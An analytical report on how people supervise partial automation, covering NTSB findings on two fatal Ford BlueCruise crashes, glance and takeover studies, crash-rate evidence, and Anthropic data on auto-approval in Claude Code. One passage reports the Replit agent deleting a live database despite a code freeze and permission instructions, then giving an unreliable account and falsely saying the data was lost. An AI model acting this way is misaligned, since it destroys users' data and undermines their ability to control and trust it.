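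The road was straight, lit and nearly empty. The Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed of just under 75 mph. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time. Neither the Ford driver nor his car's automation braked or steered.

During the last five seconds, his eyes moved back and forth between the screen and the road:

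| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

He watched the road for 1.0 second out of five, according to the glances listed in the analysis part of the NTSB's report. The factual part gives the total as at most 0.4 seconds, but that figure matches his longest single look at the road.

Throughout those five seconds, the driver monitoring system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the road restarted its five-second timer, even the last, which lasted 0.2 seconds. His longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the time needed to trigger an alert, so he could have kept alternating like this without ever getting one.

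The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. A car must detect when the driver looks away from the road for more than three seconds at a time. It must also detect when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count.

The San Antonio driver was looking away for 4.0 seconds in every five, or 80% of the time. If he kept that up, his off-road total would reach ten seconds after

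10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 seconds.

Replaying his actual glances in order gives almost the same result, 12.4 seconds, because none of his looks at the road came close to the two seconds needed to reset the count. His behaviour would have triggered a system built to Euro NCAP's rule in that time, though it would never have triggered Ford's timer.

It is much less clear whether an earlier alert would have saved the Honda's driver. The calculation assumes that the pattern continued for 12.5 seconds, but the camera system stored only five. More importantly, the Ford driver had already received two alerts, 29 and eight seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. Adding those periods to the final five seconds, the NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead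 and already visible to him. He looked up and then went back to the screen. A stricter timer would have produced more alerts, but this driver had already responded to one without resuming supervision.

The NTSB attributed his distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise. His last three looks at the navigation screen do not establish this by themselves, because people also look at navigation screens while driving ordinary cars, and each look was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car screens. The earlier alerts make the NTSB's inference more convincing. At 75 mph, a car covers about 167 metres in five seconds. Someone steering by hand who looked away for that long, twice in half a minute, would risk drifting out of the lane and would probably feel the need to look up, but BlueCruise removed that need by keeping the car in its lane.

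The NTSB also concluded that the driver understood the system's limitations. He had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed knowledgeable when he spoke to Ford's staff. But above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control deliberately does not slow down for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving, because the company feared it would brake for signs and bridges by mistake. The owner's manual warns that the system is not designed to avoid crashes, but it does not mention this cut-off. Automatic emergency braking, a separate safeguard, was on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current sensors to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to trigger braking at night and at such speeds.

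The driver was supervising a system that would not respond to the hazard ahead, and he had no specific reason to know this. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". That was inconsistent with the gaze data, although he may have believed it. A driver who looks up every second or two can feel attentive even if each glance is too short to notice that the car ahead is not moving.

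### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Its driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota. Both men died. The NTSB blamed a combination of alcohol, speed, probable phone use and over-reliance on the automation, though the evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

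The evidence for alcohol is strong. A hospital measured 0.126 grams per decilitre in her blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so investigators divided by 1.2 to get 0.105. They then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour, and estimated a level of 0.14 to 0.19 at impact, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08. Another test found cannabis, but nobody had documented when the sample was taken, and a frequent user can have the same level long after the effects have worn off.

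The driver was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The road curved, and the Hyundai was visible from at least 524 feet away. That gave her about five seconds to react at her speed, compared with 7.9 seconds at the limit. A car that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles may have blocked her view for part of that time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react at the posted limit. That conclusion does not establish that a sober and attentive driver could have avoided the crash at 72 mph.

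Ford is partly responsible for the speed. Its cars can read speed limit signs and adjust their cruising speed, but BlueCruise works without that feature. Even with it on, drivers can set the car to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB deduced that the feature was off because it would have held the car to 65 mph.

The driver was probably holding a phone. A photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence, but tests showed that it could not detect a driver looking at a phone in that position. Investigators seated a man in the same position in an identical Ford and had him look at a phone held where the object had been. The system recorded his gaze as directed at the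 windscreen every time, because its camera sits on the steering column and cannot see what is between the wheel and the glass. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but the NTSB never had access to the phone itself and could not check whether she was using an app.

The evidence is weakest for over-reliance. The NTSB inferred it from how the driver held her phone, which would have avoided alerts, and from an alert she received for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. It could not interview her or find out how well she knew the system. Alcohol at that level could explain a failure to react with or without automation.

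Ford's data show that nearly two minutes before the crash, the car was travelling at about 77 mph with BlueCruise available but not switched on. Three entries over seven seconds at that point record the driver's eyes as off the road, although these isolated readings do not establish that she looked away the whole time. She was speeding and at least intermittently looking elsewhere before BlueCruise took over the steering, so it did not start this behaviour, though it may have allowed her to continue for longer.

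In its news release on the two crashes, the NTSB (2026) said that over-reliance had contributed to both and did not mention alcohol, so a reader could think the two drivers had made the same mistake. The San Antonio crash is much better evidence of how automation affects an ordinary person's attention, because the driver showed no signs of intoxication and was using a navigation screen that came with the car.

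### What crash records leave out

The NTSB found over-reliance in all six of these cases, but that doesn't show how common it is among drivers. Suppose that people using Level 2 systems watched the road properly 95% of the time, and that the system's rare failures caused crashes only during the other 5%. Every crash report would then describe an inattentive driver, because no report is written when a driver notices a stopped car and brakes.

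Collecting more crash reports does not solve this problem unless somebody also counts all the miles driven with the system on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles. Since July 2021, NHTSA has instead required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the event. A crash counts as serious if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a tow truck.

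By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 of these reports, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers had filed 99 and 60, and 17 others had filed no more than 31 each. Tesla's systems differ from its competitors' and its owners may use them more, but the NTSB suspects that much of the gap comes from how companies find out about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports originated that way. Ford's wireless programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has gone off.

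The NTSB's percentages imply about 2,870 reports in total, of which some 2,120 were transmitted automatically, nearly all by Teslas. Without the automatic reports, Tesla would account for roughly 420 of 750, or 56% instead of 85%. This estimate is rough because some of the crashes that Tesla detected automatically would have come to light in other ways. Calculating a crash rate from either share would also require mileage data.

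The BlueCruise crashes show how easily a crash can go unreported. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff noticed a post by the driver on an online owners' forum. It learned about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when a police officer asked an NTSB investigator about BlueCruise and the NTSB contacted Ford. Both crashes were fatal, and less serious ones are presumably easier to miss.

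Comparisons between similar cars avoid some of these problems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The NTSB reports that the institute found no reduction in crash rates from Level 2 and that the institute regards these systems as a convenience. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may perform differently. The result could mean that the automation makes little difference to crash rates, or that it prevents some crashes while inattention causes others.

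### First accounts of a crash

Early crash reports often name a cause before anyone has examined the data. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove through a T-junction in a residential area of Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). That software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system despite its name.

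Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different explanation on social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as writing that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and had kept it down after the impact. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) partly support both accounts. The driver had switched the system on, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

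That makes the Katy crash a poor example of a driver who trusted the automation and stopped watching, though the driver's first statement might have suggested he had. The crash would still meet NHTSA's conditions for a Level 2 crash report, because it was fatal and the system was in use within 30 seconds of it. A count of these reports therefore includes both crashes that happened under automation and crashes that happened just after a driver had overruled it.

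The second explanation also went too far. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, wrote that the driver faced a manslaughter charge and that the NTSB had confirmed he was responsible. But in July the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. It had established that the accelerator was pressed, but not why. The driver might have mistaken it for the brake, had a medical emergency or pressed it on purpose, and each possibility would call for a different remedy.

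Accounts of an earlier Texas crash changed in a similar way. After a Tesla hit a tree near the town of Spring in April 2021, killing two men, local police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and the story spread that the men had let Autopilot drive alone. In its preliminary report, the NTSB (2021) warned against drawing conclusions about the cause. In its final report two years later, the agency concluded that the owner had been in the driver's seat and attributed the crash to his speed and his impairment by alcohol and sedating medicines.

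### A deleted database

Accidents also happen with coding assistants, but the public usually learns about them from the people involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent and posting about it daily. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

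By his account, Lemkin had not switched off any approval step. He had declared a freeze on all code changes and had repeatedly told the agent to ask for permission first. He gave these instructions in conversation, and the agent could still run commands on the live database. Lemkin complained afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. He was therefore trying to supervise more closely than the product allowed. The level of automation was higher than he intended, but not because of growing trust or fatigue. A permission prompt might have stopped the deletion if he had read it.

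Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures restrict the agent's access and do not depend on the user's vigilance.

The agent's own explanation deserves less weight. It wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty results, and many news stories repeated this as if it were a confession. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it produces a plausible answer that may be unrelated to the actual cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he later did.

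No independent body like the NTSB investigated the incident, so the public account rests on Lemkin's posts, his screenshots and Replit's response. The examples from Anthropic's incident log come from the company that makes the assistant. An investigator with access to the records would have an easier job than the NTSB in some ways, because a coding assistant can log every command it runs and every prompt the user approves, whereas the Ford cameras kept five seconds. Even a complete log would not show whether the user read a prompt before approving it.

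## How drivers behave on ordinary trips

Naturalistic driving studies cover the trips that crash records leave out, including the many on which a driver looked away and nothing happened. Researchers put cameras and sensors in cars, let volunteers drive as they normally would, and compare each person's behaviour with the automation on and off. The volunteers know about the cameras and may behave a little better than usual, but they drive in real traffic and choose when to use the automation.

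### From cabin video to data

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) describe how they lent two Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area, for four weeks each, between 2016 and 2019. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to hold the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, including a practice drive, the volunteers used the cars as if they owned them.

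Software used video of the instrument panel icons to identify which system, if any, was on. Trained analysts watched footage from a camera above the driver and marked when the driver held a phone, used the centre screen, ate, groomed or took both hands off the wheel, counting only behaviour that lasted at least half a second. The researchers reduced the result to one observation per second and kept only driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads, meaning motorways and similar roads without junctions. They dropped footage that was too dark to code, so the study provides little evidence about driving at night, when both of the BlueCruise crashes happened.

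In other studies, an analyst or an eye tracker records where the driver looks and for how long. This gives the share of time spent looking at the road and the length of each look away. These measures can disagree with a record of secondary tasks, because a driver can eat while watching the road or stare at a billboard without doing a secondary task. Neither method can identify a driver who sees a hazard and waits for the car to brake, as some did on the test track.

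### Longer looks away

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people commuting in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and another 13% on the instrument panel, which a person supervising the car has some reason to check. Autopilot mainly affected the extremes. With it on, drivers' single glances were longer, and the longest total time they spent looking away during a cluster of glances also increased. The San Antonio driver's alternation between screen and road was one such cluster. An average would hide these episodes, but a single one at the wrong moment can lead to a crash.

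*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) used a larger set of recordings to compare drivers' glances just before and just after they switched Autopilot off. It covered 290 such occasions on highways, none of them an emergency. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. Most were down or to the centre of the dashboard and unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted longer than NHTSA's two-second guideline for in-car screens. ScienceAlert reports 4% with Autopilot off.

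Drivers using Autopilot also glanced less often at mirrors and other places that matter for driving. Morando and colleagues found little difference in the length of on-road glances, so drivers don't seem to have made up for the long looks away by watching the road for longer in between.

For *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, researchers filmed 16 Tesla owners, all daily Autopilot users, for three days. The drivers' glances away from the road somewhat resembled those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, but varied much more. Whether they were looking at the road was unrelated to whether their hands were on the wheel. Like the test-track crashes, this is a reason to doubt torque sensors as a measure of attention.

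Hand position still affects how quickly a driver can act. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, observed 14 people using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system. The drivers had their hands off the wheel for more than three quarters of the time the system was on, as its design allows. When the system disengaged on its own, drivers took over in about 2.4 seconds if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if they were on it. At 70 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds.

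### Weeks of use

If complacency and learned trust work as psychologists propose, drivers' attention should get worse with experience. A 2021 study led by Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested this with ten drivers of the Volvo S90. They were more likely to handle a device or take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but only in the last two weeks of a four-week trial. A large increase in hands-off driving accounted for part of the change. IIHS suggested in its announcement of the results, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), that some drivers were developing a false sense of security.

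*Rinse and repeat* used the same analysis on three groups. The percentages below cover all their driving on limited-access roads, with and without automation.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Time spent on any visual-manual task | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| Time spent holding a phone | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Time with both hands off the wheel | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
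| Distraction with Pilot Assist over the month | Rose | Rose | High throughout |

Groups A and B became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, as the 2021 study would predict. Group C's distraction was high from the start and stayed high. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Group C drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they had Pilot Assist on. Their overall figure was 22.6%, so they must have been distracted for a smaller share of the time with it off.

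Reagan and colleagues could not establish why group C differed. Volvo had updated the cars' software twice by then, improving the lane centring and strengthening the warnings. The researchers had also changed how they recruited drivers, and the training for group C emphasised the benefits of the systems, while earlier groups had heard more about the limits. Any of these changes could have contributed, as could chance, because one or two heavy phone users make a large difference in a group of nine. The comparison between assisted and manual driving is more reliable because it compares each group with itself, and it came out the same way in all three groups.

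The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019) published an analysis by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute of two naturalistic studies, one of people driving their own cars and one of people who borrowed unfamiliar cars for a few weeks. Owners were more likely to be distracted with the assistance running than without it, but borrowers were not. Owners' greater experience may explain the difference, but people who buy such a car may also trust the technology more or less than people who agree to borrow one, or want it for different reasons. The Volvo trials avoid that problem by following the same people over time, but four weeks is short compared with the years an owner keeps a car.

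### Evidence that drivers still respond in time

A driver may look away more often and still be ready to handle a difficult moment. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called this ability functional vigilance. To measure it, they examined 18,928 occasions on which drivers had switched Autopilot off. Annotators decided whether each involved a "tricky situation" and, if so, whether the driver had anticipated it or responded promptly. Several people annotated each of the roughly 8,700 tricky situations until they agreed.

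The results were very favourable to the drivers. Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives the breakdown:

| Driver's response | Share of tricky situations |
|---|---|
| Acted before the situation developed | 90.6% |
| Responded quickly once it had | 4.5% |
| Responded slowly or missed it | 0% |
| Other | 4.9% |

Fridman and colleagues concluded that these drivers maintained functional vigilance even though they used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. This seriously challenges the view that supervision collapses once a car steers itself. The study measures whether drivers catch problems, which is the purpose of supervision, while glance studies measure only whether they are looking at the road. It also covers far more driving than any experiment.

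However, the annotators started from disengagements. If a driver failed to notice a hazard, and the car coped or another road user moved out of the way, the driver may never have switched Autopilot off, leaving the annotators nothing to review. This partly explains why the researchers found no missed situations.

It is also a smaller amount of evidence than it seems. The cars covered 323,384 miles, of which 34.8% is about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length rules out only rates above one failure every

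112,500 ÷ 3 = 37,500 miles.

This record therefore cannot rule out that drivers miss a tricky situation nearly 15 times as often as ordinary drivers crash (about once every 550,000 miles). Most misses would not end in a crash, so the comparison does not show that these drivers are dangerous. But it does mean that the study could not have detected the kind of rare lapses recorded in the NTSB's files.

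The drivers may have done so well because they met tricky situations often, about once every 13 miles on Autopilot. Frequent corrections keep drivers in practice, as frequent faults did for the laboratory volunteers who watched only the gauges. Autopilot has changed a great deal since 2019, and drivers get less practice as such systems improve.

The drivers were also a small group of Tesla owners who had agreed to be filmed. Early adopters may understand a technology's faults better than later buyers, or trust it more. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* criticised Elon Musk for citing the results as evidence of Autopilot's safety while glossing over such caveats.

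Like Fridman and colleagues, Stapel and colleagues found reassuring behaviour. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* cites their on-road study, which found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving.

### Sixteen thousand takeovers

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the largest recent collection of takeovers, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after. Openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install in their own cars, recorded the clips. It was driving in about a third of them, and the manufacturer's system was driving in the rest.

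About 60% of the takeovers were planned manoeuvres, such as turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and studied 6,206 takeovers that occurred while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged in 65.6% of cases. This is weak evidence that they were alert, because the median gap was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake usually switches these systems off. The order of events mainly reflects how the systems work.

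Wang and Zhou measured danger around takeovers by time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on another vehicle when the driver took over, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

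That pattern does not mean that the drivers reacted late. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c*, and the car behind slows relative to the one ahead at a rate *b*, then time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + *sb* / *c*².

Time to collision starts to rise only when the driver's braking, *b*, exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap between the cars. For a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, time to collision is three seconds, and it keeps falling until the driver brakes firmly, at more than 3.3 metres per second squared. Even an alert driver needs a moment to brake that hard. Wang and Zhou estimate that three quarters of the closing conflicts had resolved within five seconds.

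They also found signs that drivers had been watching the car's behaviour. They fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after takeover, then used it to predict what a person would have done just before. The more the automated car departed from that prediction by closing too fast, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. Drivers seem to step in when the car fails to brake as they would have done. However, adding this measure to a model that already included speeds and distances improved its predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

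Some of these interventions probably mattered a good deal. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and classed 323 as rapid approaches to a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the driver took over. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. The recordings don't show which component was at fault, but a driver who brakes in that situation is doing what the designers of Level 2 assumed drivers would do.

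The dataset records only takeovers, so it leaves out drivers who never notice a stopped car, which is the opposite of the bias in crash reports. The clips also do not show the driver's face, so Wang and Zhou could not tell whether someone who braked hard had been watching all along or had just looked up from a phone. Together with Fridman and colleagues' results, the clips show that many drivers catch the automation's errors, but neither study can show what proportion go uncaught.

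### Do drivers look away because the road is easy?

In glance studies, the effect of automation can be hard to separate from the effect of the road. People tend to switch assistance on where driving is undemanding, and they might look away more on those roads even if they were steering themselves. *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (Morando) found that glances depended closely on lighting, on whether the driver was following another car, and on the automation. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) notes that drivers use these systems much more on motorways than on smaller roads, and less on curves. A study that pooled all driving would therefore compare straight motorways with town streets and could find an effect of automation where none existed.

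The main studies avoid this crude mistake to different degrees.

| Study | What it holds roughly constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and Carney | Driver, car, stretch of interstate | Traffic when the driver chose to use Autopilot |
| Reagan and colleagues | Driver, car, type of road, speed above 25 mph | Traffic, weather, curves |
| Morando and colleagues | Driver, trip, place | The driver's reason for taking over |

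Comparing the moments before and after a takeover keeps the road nearly constant, but the driver's task changes. In Wang and Zhou's clips, most takeovers preceded a turn, a lane change or a stop, and a person about to leave a motorway has good reason to look at the road and mirrors. The highway takeovers that Morando and colleagues studied probably include many of this kind. If so, some of the gap between 22% and 4% comes from extra attention to a coming manoeuvre, and the true effect of Autopilot on steady driving is likely to be smaller.

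In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways, glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18% immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Traffic cannot explain a change that quick, but the drivers' intentions might, since someone may switch Autopilot on in order to read a message. Whether drivers look away because Autopilot is on or switch it on in order to look away hardly matters for safety, because the automation makes the long look away possible in either case, but it does matter for predicting what would happen if the same person had no such system.

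Reagan and colleagues also cite field trials that found similar differences in attention, which varied with experience, even though researchers set the route and decided when drivers used the automation. The increase within groups A and B is also hard to attribute to road conditions, unless drivers began using Pilot Assist in easier conditions as the month went on. Road conditions probably inflate some of the published differences but are unlikely to account for all of them.

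Drivers are also being partly sensible when they choose easy stretches to look away, since a driver who puts the phone down in heavy traffic is managing the risk. But they judge the risk by what is usually on the road, and on the interstate in San Antonio that did not include a stopped car.

### From attention to crash rates

Research on ordinary driving associates distraction with more crashes, but this doesn't show that Level 2 cars crash more often, because the automation may also prevent crashes. Adaptive cruise control keeps longer gaps and brakes less sharply than many people do. Cicchino cites a field study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

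Insurance records are one way to measure the net effect on safety. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compares claims for cars with different equipment. HLDI initially wrote that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, appeared to be preventing crashes. But IIHS (2020) acknowledged that the data covered fewer than 9,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle insured for one year) and that the result was not statistically significant. Using more data, IIHS (2024) reports that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but that ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction.

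BMWs showed a similar pattern. Those with warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. But the cars with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and in some models worked at higher speeds. The better braking system may explain the extra benefit. Adding BMW's lane centring made no significant difference.

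Claims data do not record the type of road, so a large number of minor car-park collisions could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. She compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance features. As a check, she repeated the comparison for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use these systems and the Nissan's lane centring works only behind another vehicle.

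| Car and crash type | Road | Crash rate with partial automation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | Limited-access | 26% lower | 45% lower to no difference |
| Nissan, rear-end | 35 mph or less | 43% lower | 59% to 20% lower |
| Nissan, lane departure | Limited-access | 25% lower | 44% lower to no difference |
| Nissan, lane departure | 35 mph or less | 31% lower | 49% to 7% lower |
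| BMW, lane departure | Limited-access | 11% lower | 32% lower to 17% higher |

Cars with ProPILOT Assist had a quarter fewer rear-end crashes (first row), but the apparent benefit was at least as large where the system was mostly off (second row), so something else about the cars or their owners must explain much of it. Better headlights may be one reason, since Nissans with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

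Her data provide no convincing evidence that it causes them, either. They record whether a car had the system, not whether it was on. In one trial of Volvo drivers, average use ranged from 8% to 20% of motorway miles depending on the version. Suppose BMW owners used theirs for 10% of such miles, and that their risk doubled whenever it was on. Their overall crash rate on those roads would be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1

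times the rate without the system. A 10% increase lies within the interval in the last row, so Cicchino's analysis could not have excluded a doubling of risk during use. It could not have excluded a halving either. The finding that drivers look away more and the finding that crash rates hardly differ are therefore compatible, and a study that compares whole cars cannot reveal whether the distraction is harmless.

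At best, partial automation could prevent only a small share of crashes. Only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking would already prevent some of those. The evidence is much stronger for features that act only in an emergency. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated such features on its 2015 to 2023 cars.

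### The NTSB's verdict and Tesla's figures

In March 2026 the NTSB drew on this research at its hearing on the two BlueCruise crashes. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said hands-free systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements" (quoted in Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*). She criticised carmakers for advertising them as safety improvements and contrasted them with automatic braking. In its report, the NTSB wrote more cautiously that Level 2 systems do "not necessarily enhance safety" and called for continued assessment.

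The agency's main crash-rate evidence was Cicchino's study, but the systems in it required drivers to hold the wheel, so it did not test hands-free driving. The closest evidence on hands-free driving is a comparison by Leslie and colleagues, which Cicchino cites. It found no meaningful difference in rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways between General Motors vehicles with and without Super Cruise. This supports the NTSB's view that nobody has demonstrated a safety benefit, but not the stronger claim that hands-free systems make driving more dangerous overall.

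Tesla has argued the other side with figures from its own fleet, publishing lower crash rates for miles driven on Autopilot than for miles driven with only its active safety features. Unlike Cicchino, the company knows when the system was on. The objection is to what it compares those miles with. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. In 2021 interstates carried 26% of US traffic but had 10% of the crashes. Their crash rate per mile was therefore

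0.10 ÷ 0.26 = 0.38

of the national average. A feature that did nothing for safety, but that people used only on interstates, would appear to cut crashes by 62% against that average. Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the share of motorway driving in a 2024 paper, and according to Cicchino he found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

Comparing Teslas with the whole national fleet adds other differences, because the average American car is older and less likely to have emergency braking, and its driver may differ in age and habits. Takeovers also complicate any company's figures. Drivers use the automation for the easy miles and take over for the difficult ones, and in Wang and Zhou's recordings the danger often peaked just after a takeover. A count that included only crashes with the system on at impact would attribute crashes at that point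 to the human driver. NHTSA's 30-second reporting rule avoids this, but it also includes crashes like the one in Katy.

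## How programmers use automatic approval in coding assistants

The companies that make coding assistants can use their logs to count approvals and interruptions across millions of sessions, but they can't tell from the logs how carefully users read the approval prompts.

### Approvals, interruptions and long turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. To see how habits change with experience, it compared sessions from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, grouped by how many sessions the user had already completed.

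Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the assistant act without manual approval, in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn auto-approve on.

Users can also supervise Claude by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic measured the share of turns that users interrupted. A turn begins when Claude starts work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. New users, with about ten sessions of experience, interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

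Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how users supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the averages don't establish it. To reach 750 sessions between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February, a user had to average almost five a day, so the figures for experienced users describe unusually heavy users. People who turn on auto-approve in their first week may be the ones who go on to use the tool most. Average auto-approve use would then rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

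The interruption rate also combines auto-approved sessions with manual ones. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is

0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 15% = 9%,

which matches Anthropic's figure even though nobody is watching the auto-approved sessions. This is an extreme case and probably false, but ruling it out would take separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session.

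Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If those shares hold for experienced users, they stopped Claude to correct it or give it context in about 3% of turns.

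Turn length is a rougher measure of autonomy. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so perhaps one session in 250 contained a turn that long.

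The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

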